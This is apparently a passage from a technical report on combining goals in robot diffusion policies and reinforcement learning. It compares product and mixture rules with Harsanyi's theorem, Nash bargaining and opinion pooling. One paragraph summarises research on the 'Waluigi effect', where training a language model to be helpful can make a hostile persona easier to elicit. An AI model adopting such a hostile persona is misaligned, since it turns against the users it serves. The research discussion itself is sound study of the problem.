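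*CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a fixed policy that explores unfamiliar situations with one that learns to earn reward. The robot gathers experience by following a weighted average of the two policies' scores. With one learning algorithm, this raised the average return of a simulated four-legged robot from −24 to 1,425 over five runs. The robot uses only the reward-seeking policy in the final test, so the result shows that the combination collects useful experience, not that it performs the task well. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the averaged score exactly matches the geometric mean of the two policies' distributions at each noise level, but that the resulting distributions may not form one valid denoising process.

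Averaging is riskier when there are several ways to succeed. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) describes long plans made by joining short overlapping segments. If one segment passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, their scores nearly cancel where the segments meet, which can leave the plan heading into the obstacle. If each segment were equally likely to pass on either side, independently of the others, eight segments would all pass on the same side less than 1 per cent of the time.

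### Negated conditions in practice

A negated condition often specifies too little about what to do instead. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* gives the example of "not dark", which could mean a bright picture or random noise. A robot told only to avoid an action could likewise move in useless or dangerous ways.

*CCDP* (Razmjoo, Calinon and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by turning "not that action" into a positive condition. For example, when a robot fails to open a door by pushing, it should try another movement that people have demonstrated. The method searches the demonstrations for actions taken in similar situations that differ enough from the failed one, and trains a diffusion model on these alternatives. After several failures, it multiplies the resulting distributions, so each failure rules out a region of actions while the demonstrations keep the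 robot's behaviour sensible. This is closer to subtracting a likelihood from 1 than to dividing by it. The method assumes that an action that failed once will fail again, and that the demonstrations contain one that works.

*Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) uses a similar idea for spoken instructions. It pairs an instruction such as "place any food except the chips on the plate" with the positive instructions that satisfy it and the one it excludes. Robots can then learn negation from existing demonstrations of what to do. Like the Boolean task algebra, this requires a designer who can list the alternatives.

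Other methods push the robot away from bad outcomes directly. *DynaGuide* (2025) predicts the results of a robot's movements and steers its policy away from undesired outcomes and towards desired ones, but offers little control over how the robot achieves them. *PPGuide* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise actions associated with success or failure, then uses the classifier's gradients to guide the policy towards success and away from failure. According to the paper, strong, constant guidance towards success can destabilise the policy, because an action that is crucial at one moment may be irrelevant at another. Applying the guidance at every other denoising step worked almost as well as at every step and needed less computation.

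## Whether these operations go beyond a sum of utilities

Any rule that turns an outcome's likelihoods into one number gives the outcome a single score, as an ordinary utility function does. This is true of mixtures and negations even though they change rewards nonlinearly. Whether the resulting utility function is a weighted sum of the goals' own utilities depends on how each goal ranks gambles.

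### The deflationary argument

Suppose a rule f combines the likelihoods of each outcome x, and define

u(x) = f(L₁(x), L₂(x))

An agent that maximises the expected value of u is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, whatever f is. A designer could have written down u directly, without mentioning likelihoods. The same is true when x is a whole path.

Several of the rules even rank outcomes by a sum, once we choose the right scale for each goal's utility.

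| Rule | Utility to add up for each goal |
|---|---|
| Product | log L |
| Mixture | L |
| Generalised mean with a positive power τ | L^τ |
| At least one of several independent goals | −log(1 − L) |

On the likelihood scale, negating a goal gives it a negative weight, because 1 − L differs from −L by a constant. "Exactly one" is an ordinary utility function, but it can't be written as a weighted sum of the goals' utilities on any scale, because whether success at goal 1 helps depends on goal 2.

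The penalty for departing from the reference policy is an exception to the argument. Under the product, A and C both have a reward of −2.41. In the left room, choosing either for certain adds a penalty of 0.69, while tossing a fair coin between them adds none. The agent therefore strictly prefers the coin toss to either result, which no expected-utility maximiser does. But an agent with a single goal has the same penalty, so this preference doesn't come from combining goals.

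### What changing the weights can't do

A defender of these operations can reply that they select outcomes that no weighted sum on the original scale selects. Suppose the designer adds likelihoods with weights w and 1 − w. A then scores 0.1 + 0.8w and C scores 0.9 − 0.8w. These scores always average 0.5, so at least one of them beats B's 0.4, and no choice of weights selects B, although the product does. B is a reasonable choice because no other outcome is better for both goals, but weighted sums miss it because it lies below the straight line that joins A and C on a graph of the two likelihoods.

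The problem is reversed on the reward scale. For any weights that sum to one, the scores of A and C average −1.20 and B scores −0.92, so every weighted sum of rewards ranks B above at least one of the other two. The equal mixture, however, ranks both A and C above B.

This matters in practice to a designer who can adjust only the weights on a fixed set of rewards. It doesn't settle the theoretical question, because the product and the mixture are each a weighted sum on their own scale. To say that one of them goes beyond adding utilities, we need a reason to think that a particular scale measures the goals' utilities.

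### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave such a reason in 1955, using lotteries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain his theorem with little mathematics. It assumes that each individual's ranking of lotteries, and the overall ranking, satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory:

- completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other;
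- transitivity: if one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third;
- independence: adding the same chance of a third lottery to two others doesn't change which is better;
- continuity: no lottery is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it always decides the comparison.

A further assumption, ex-ante Pareto, links the individual rankings to the overall one. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Harsanyi concludes that the overall utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

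We can apply this to goals by saying that a goal prefers whichever lottery gives it the higher expected utility. Its preferences between lotteries then fix its utility scale. Goal 1 ranks A first and C last, so we can set their utilities to 1 and 0. The utility of B is then the probability p at which goal 1 is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. This p is 0.63 if goal 1's utility is its log-likelihood and 0.375 if its utility is the likelihood itself, so the two scales describe goals that accept different gambles.

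The proof needs only a few steps. Write U(a, b) for the overall utility of an outcome with utility a for goal 1 and b for goal 2, and set U(0, 0) to zero. Compare two coin tosses. The first gives (a, b) or (0, 0), and the second gives (a, 0) or (0, b). Each goal has the same chances in both, so by ex-ante Pareto the two are equally good overall. Calculating their expected utilities gives

U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b)

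When goal 2 stays at zero, ex-ante Pareto requires the overall ranking of lotteries to match goal 1's, so U(a, 0) = w₁a for some weight w₁. Likewise, U(0, b) = w₂b, and the overall utility is w₁a + w₂b.

This version assumes that any utility for one goal can occur with any utility for the other. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that other proofs avoid this assumption, although the weights may then not be unique. The theorem also doesn't determine what the weights should be. If we can compare how well different goals are achieved, a principle of impartiality fixes the weights by requiring that swapping two goals' levels makes no difference.

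### Testing the operations on lotteries

Under the theorem, the test for each operation is whether it ever picks a lottery when every goal prefers another. One case to check is the choice between B for certain and an even gamble on A and C.

| What we calculate | B for certain | Even gamble on A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Each goal's expected log-likelihood | −0.92 | −1.20 |
| Each goal's expected likelihood | 0.4 | 0.5 |
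| Expected log of the product | −1.83 | −2.41 |
| Expected mixed likelihood | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If each goal's utility is its log-likelihood, B is better for both goals, but the mixture ranks the gamble higher. If each goal's utility is instead its likelihood, the gamble is better for both, but the product ranks B higher. Each operation matches the goals' shared ranking only on its own scale, which is log-likelihood for the product and likelihood for the mixture. The dispute is therefore about which scale measures a goal's attitude to risk.

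The designer can sometimes determine whether a goal's utility is its likelihood or its log-likelihood. If the likelihoods are actual probabilities of success and only success matters, each goal's utility is its likelihood, and the mixture respects the goals' shared preference. In ordinary reinforcement learning, agents maximise expected reward, so each goal's utility is its log-likelihood, and the product respects that preference instead.

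A second test, which doesn't depend on the scale, adds two outcomes, one with a likelihood of 0.9 for both goals and one with 0.1 for both. A coin toss between these gives each goal an even chance of 0.9 or 0.1, and so does a coin toss between A and C. The two gambles are equally good for each goal however we measure its utility, so ex-ante Pareto requires the agent to be indifferent between them.

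| What the agent maximises | 0.9 for both or 0.1 for both | A or C |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log of the product | −2.41 | −2.41 |
| Expected mixed likelihood | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected product | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Expected log of the mixed likelihood | −1.20 | −0.69 |

The last two rows describe ordinary expected-utility maximisers, but their utility functions are not weighted sums of the goals' utilities on any scale.

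The third row describes an agent that maximises the chance that both goals succeed. Its choices depend on whether the successes occur together, which a weighted sum ignores. This is right for a robot that has to fetch a cup without breaking a vase, if a broken vase makes the cup worthless. The two goals are then parts of one goal, and there is no reason to respect the preferences of each part separately.

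The last row is harder to defend. It describes an agent that treats the log-sum-exp as an ordinary reward in a random environment and prefers gambles in which one goal succeeds when the other fails. A designer who would be satisfied by either goal might want this. But if the likelihoods are literal chances of success, maximising the expected mixed likelihood is simpler and passes the test. The difference disappears for a single plan in a deterministic environment.

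### Risk and inequality

The best-known objection to Harsanyi's theorem accepts its premises but questions what it shows. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Amartya Sen argued that Harsanyi's theorems were hardly relevant to social ethics. The utilities in the theorem's sum represent choices between lotteries and need not measure how well off anyone is.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the theorem alone doesn't establish utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. For example, if utility is the square root of well-being, two people with five units each have a higher total utility than one with ten and another with none. Adding such utilities gives prioritarianism, which gives more weight to a gain when the recipient is worse off. The theorem still links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. Someone who is neutral about risks to well-being should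 maximise total well-being, and someone who is averse to such risks should give priority to the worse off.

The same link holds for goals if we treat the likelihood as a measure of how well each goal is served. The mixture is neutral about both risk to a single goal and inequality between goals, while the product is averse to both. A generalised mean with τ = ½ ranks B equal to an even gamble on A and C, because both give each goal an expected utility of 0.632 on the square-root scale. A, B and C also tie in the combined ranking, which is why the compromise stopped ranking first at that value of τ in the language-model section.

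One could complete the case for utilitarianism by arguing for Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one lottery is better for a person than another if its expected well-being is higher. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note John Broome's view that the hypothesis is implausible at first sight, because a person would then have no reason to refuse a double-or-quits bet on their own well-being. The corresponding claim is much easier to defend for a goal that either succeeds or fails, because the overall chance of success in a gamble is the average of the chances in its outcomes.

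### Objections to the premises

Other critics reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Some accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but not for lotteries. For example, the even gamble on A and C gives both goals a higher expected likelihood than B, but it is certain to leave one of them with a likelihood of 0.1. A designer who cares about how the goals end up could therefore choose B, and the product would then be acceptable on the likelihood scale as well. A defender of the Pareto principle would reply that choosing B makes every goal's prospects worse. The principle expresses the idea that the overall ranking should depend only on what is good for individuals, and rejecting it requires some other value, such as equality.

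Independence also has critics, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite Peter Diamond as an early one. If A and C are equally good overall, Independence implies that a coin toss between them is as good as either. Many people think the coin toss is better, because it gives both sides a fair chance. One reply is to count the fairness as part of the outcome, so that "C after a fair toss" and "C without a toss" have different utilities. This preserves the axiom but weakens the theorem, since the utilities can then reflect almost any preference about procedures.

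Completeness may be the least realistic assumption for a designer who doesn't know how to weigh two goals. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, show that a more general form of the theorem holds without it. Sets of utility functions represent the individual and social preferences, and a set of weighted sums replaces the single sum. For example, suppose the designer adds log-likelihoods and will commit only to a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 for goal 1. B ranks above A for every weight below 0.63 and above C for every weight above 0.37, so it comes first for every weight in the designer's range. A and C remain unranked relative to each other, because some permitted weights favour A and others favour C.

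### Nash bargaining and geometric rationality

Bargaining theory has its own product rule. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of each party's expected gain over what it would get if the parties failed to agree:

(E[u₁] − d₁) × (E[u₂] − d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the utilities without an agreement, called the disagreement point. If each goal's utility is its likelihood and disagreement means certain failure, d₁ and d₂ are zero. The rule is then the same as product composition for outcomes that are certain, but differs for lotteries because it averages the utilities before multiplying them.

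| Option | Expected product of likelihoods | Product of expected likelihoods (Nash) |
|---|---|---|
| A or C for certain | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B for certain | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Even gamble on A and C | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The Nash product ranks the gamble first, with a score of 0.25. Adding the stored soft Q-functions gave the left door the same score, which was wrong when the agent needed both goals to succeed. But 0.25 is the correct value of an even gamble behind that door for a bargainer who wants to give each party a good chance.

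Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, groups Nash bargaining with Kelly betting and other methods that tend to maximise a geometric expectation, which is the exponential of an expected logarithm. In Kelly betting, a gambler chooses stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Nash bargaining takes the logarithm of each party's expected utility, then averages over the parties. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains that a random choice can score higher than a fixed one in Nash bargaining because the objective multiplies utilities. The parties bargain over the probabilities of actions instead of over a single action.

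The Nash rule departs further from a sum of utilities than any operation on the likelihoods of separate outcomes. It gives A and C the same score but strictly prefers a coin toss between them, so it violates independence and no utility function over outcomes can represent it. It still satisfies ex-ante Pareto, because raising both goals' expected gains raises their product. Maximising the expected product of likelihoods satisfies the axioms of expected utility but violates ex-ante Pareto. By Harsanyi's theorem, any rule other than a weighted sum must violate ex-ante Pareto or at least one of those axioms.

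Violating independence can lead an agent to abandon its own plans. Suppose that half the time chance forces outcome A, and otherwise the agent can choose A, C or an even coin toss between them. If the agent plans in advance, it should plan to choose C. Each goal then has an expected likelihood of 0.5, for a Nash product of 0.25, while planning to toss the coin gives 0.7 and 0.3, for a product of 0.21. But if the agent recalculates once it reaches the choice, the coin toss has a product of 0.25 and C only 0.09, so the agent would accept some loss to switch from C to the coin toss.

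Garrabrant accepts the violation. He thinks the agent should keep to the plan it would have made in advance, because goal 1 had its share in the cases where chance forced A. This avoids the payment, but the agent must give weight to events that it knows didn't happen. The disagreement over whether that is fair or irrational is the same as the one about Diamond's coin toss.

The Nash rule has a practical advantage over a weighted sum, because multiplying one goal's utilities and disagreement point by ten doesn't change the choice. The choice does depend on where the disagreement point is set, and a goal with a better fallback gets more. For example, raising goal 1's disagreement point from 0 to 0.2 raises the best probability of A from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

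Even here, a sum can partly match the product. Garrabrant shows that, for a fixed set of lotteries, one can rescale the utilities so that the Nash solution has both the highest total and the highest minimum. The example needs no rescaling, because every gamble on A and C has a total expected likelihood of 1 and the even gamble has the highest minimum. But the right scaling depends on which options are available, so a designer who fixed the weights in advance couldn't reproduce the Nash rule's choices in every situation.

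### Linear and logarithmic pools

Statisticians have studied the parallel problem of merging several experts' probability distributions into one. Genest and Zidek (1986) survey the early theory in *Combining Probability Distributions*. The two standard methods are the linear pool, a weighted average of the distributions, and the logarithmic pool, which multiplies them with exponents that sum to one.

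*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares the two operations by the conditions each satisfies. The table leaves out pools that give all the weight to one expert.

| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| If all the experts agree completely, the pool agrees with them | yes | yes |
| The pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event | yes | no |
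| Updating on shared evidence before or after pooling gives the same result | no | yes |
| Events that every expert considers independent stay independent | no | no |

With more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools have both of the first two properties. The second property prevents anyone from manipulating the result by choosing the categories. In the two-door example, an agent with either goal alone goes left with probability 5/9, or about 0.56, and an equal linear pool gives the same probability. An equal logarithmic pool over A, B and C gives the left door only 0.43, because the two agents disagree about what to do behind it. If the categories were just "left" and "right", the logarithmic pool would also give 0.56.

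In this example, the logarithmic pool also violates a Pareto condition for probabilities, because both agents are more likely to go left than right but the pool makes going right more likely. In a survey of axioms, Dietrich credits Philippe Mongin with characterising linear pools by a probabilistic version of the weak Pareto principle. Pareto conditions therefore lead to weighted sums for probabilities as well as for utilities. Here, though, the logarithmic pool seems to give the better answer, since the agents agree on the left door for opposite reasons.

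The logarithmic pool's main advantage is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose both agents see evidence that is half as likely under A as under B or C. With the linear pool, A's probability is 0.18 if the agents update before their distributions are averaged and 0.16 if the average is updated instead. With the logarithmic pool, it is 0.12 in either order. When we combine goals, a requirement that applies to all of them plays the role of the evidence, so a designer using the logarithmic pool can add it at any stage. A mixture of likelihoods also avoids the inconsistency, because its blend weights change along with the likelihoods.

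Dietrich and List argue that the right method depends on what the experts know. If two experts share all their evidence and both give an event a probability of 0.9, the combined probability should also be 0.9. If each has separate evidence, their agreement is stronger support for the event, and Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities without taking a root. With a uniform prior, this gives 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Choosing whether to take a root is similar to the earlier choice between averaging and adding rewards.

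Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, offer another defence of the logarithmic pool. Their ideal is to update on each expert's opinion by Bayes' rule, and they find conditions under which this gives the same result as the logarithmic pool. They describe the conditions as restrictive.

Such arguments are about finding the truth, so they apply to goals only when they are estimates of one correct goal. Otherwise the choice is about fairness. Dietrich and List think the linear pool can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of using evidence.

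### Agents as outcome distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, use pooling to ask when several agents would benefit from merging into one. They represent each agent i by a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, which stands for both what the agent expects and what it tries to bring about. Its welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They justify this by pointing out that language models train on log-probability. An agent gains from joining a group with distribution P if its expected welfare is higher under P than under its own distribution:

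Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ] > 0

With two possible outcomes, merging two different agents with a logarithmic pool cannot benefit one without harming the other. The pooled probability lies between the two agents' own probabilities, and an agent gains only if pooling raises the probability of the outcome it considers more likely. If the agents give the first outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, a pool with equal weights gives it 0.79. The first agent gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25. If the agents favour different outcomes, both lose.

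For any number of outcomes, the gain equals

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ Pᵢ)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how random a distribution is. This explains why a linear pool can never benefit every agent. Averaging different distributions gives a result with more entropy than they have on average, and the KL divergence is never negative. The weighted average of the gains is therefore below zero, so at least one agent loses.

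A logarithmic pool can benefit everyone if there are three or more outcomes. Lee and colleagues prove this with agents that mostly agree on one outcome but each give some probability to a different alternative.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Cinema | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Concert | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
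| Person 1's expected welfare | −0.54 | −1.07 | −0.81 | −0.51 |

Person 1 gains 0.03 by joining the logarithmic pool, and by symmetry so does person 2, but each would lose 0.27 in the linear pool. Lee and colleagues compare the linear pool to choosing a dictator at random, because one agent's choice can be very bad for another.

Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can benefit from a merger while one of its own subagents loses. They also show that for some sets of agents, no positive weights let every agent benefit.

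Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out a hostile persona. They prove that if a helpful persona gains weight while the model's overall distribution barely changes, and no persona aligned with it loses weight, then an opposed persona must gain weight. This result depends mostly on the requirement that the distribution barely changes, because something then has to cancel the helpful persona's gain. We can't use the theory to identify which personas a model contains, because any distribution without zeros can be split into any number of different subagents. Lee and colleagues say that these subagents need not correspond to identifiable parts of a network.

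The logarithmic pool is a familiar way of combining goals. Lee and colleagues derive it by taking a weighted sum of the agents' log-probabilities, for which they cite Harsanyi, and turning the result back into a distribution. They add the claim that everyone can gain from the merger, and this claim depends on how they measure welfare.

By the formula for Δᵢ, an agent can gain only if the pool is less random than the agent's own distribution. But an agent can become less random without a partner. If person 1 squared their probabilities and rescaled them, they would stay at home 95 per cent of the time, and their expected welfare would rise to −0.30. Always staying at home would raise it to −0.22. Both are much better than the −0.51 from merging, so the merger looks beneficial only because the comparison assumes that person 1 acts more randomly than is good for them.

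The appeal to training doesn't remove this difficulty. Training rewards a language model for giving high probability to text that people wrote, not for producing outcomes that it already considers probable. Similarly, a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.9 scores well if it rains, whether or not they want rain.

One could instead choose a measure under which Pᵢ is the agent's best behaviour. The soft objective from the start of the report does this. With a reward of log Pᵢ, a temperature of 1 and a uniform reference policy, the agent's expected reward minus penalty is, up to a constant,

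E_P[log Pᵢ] + H(P) = −KL(P ‖ Pᵢ)

This is highest when P equals Pᵢ, so every agent loses by joining any pool that differs from its own distribution. The logarithmic pool then has a more modest justification, because Lee and colleagues also prove that it minimises the weighted sum of these losses. In the example, each person loses 0.12 in the logarithmic pool and 0.17 in the linear one.
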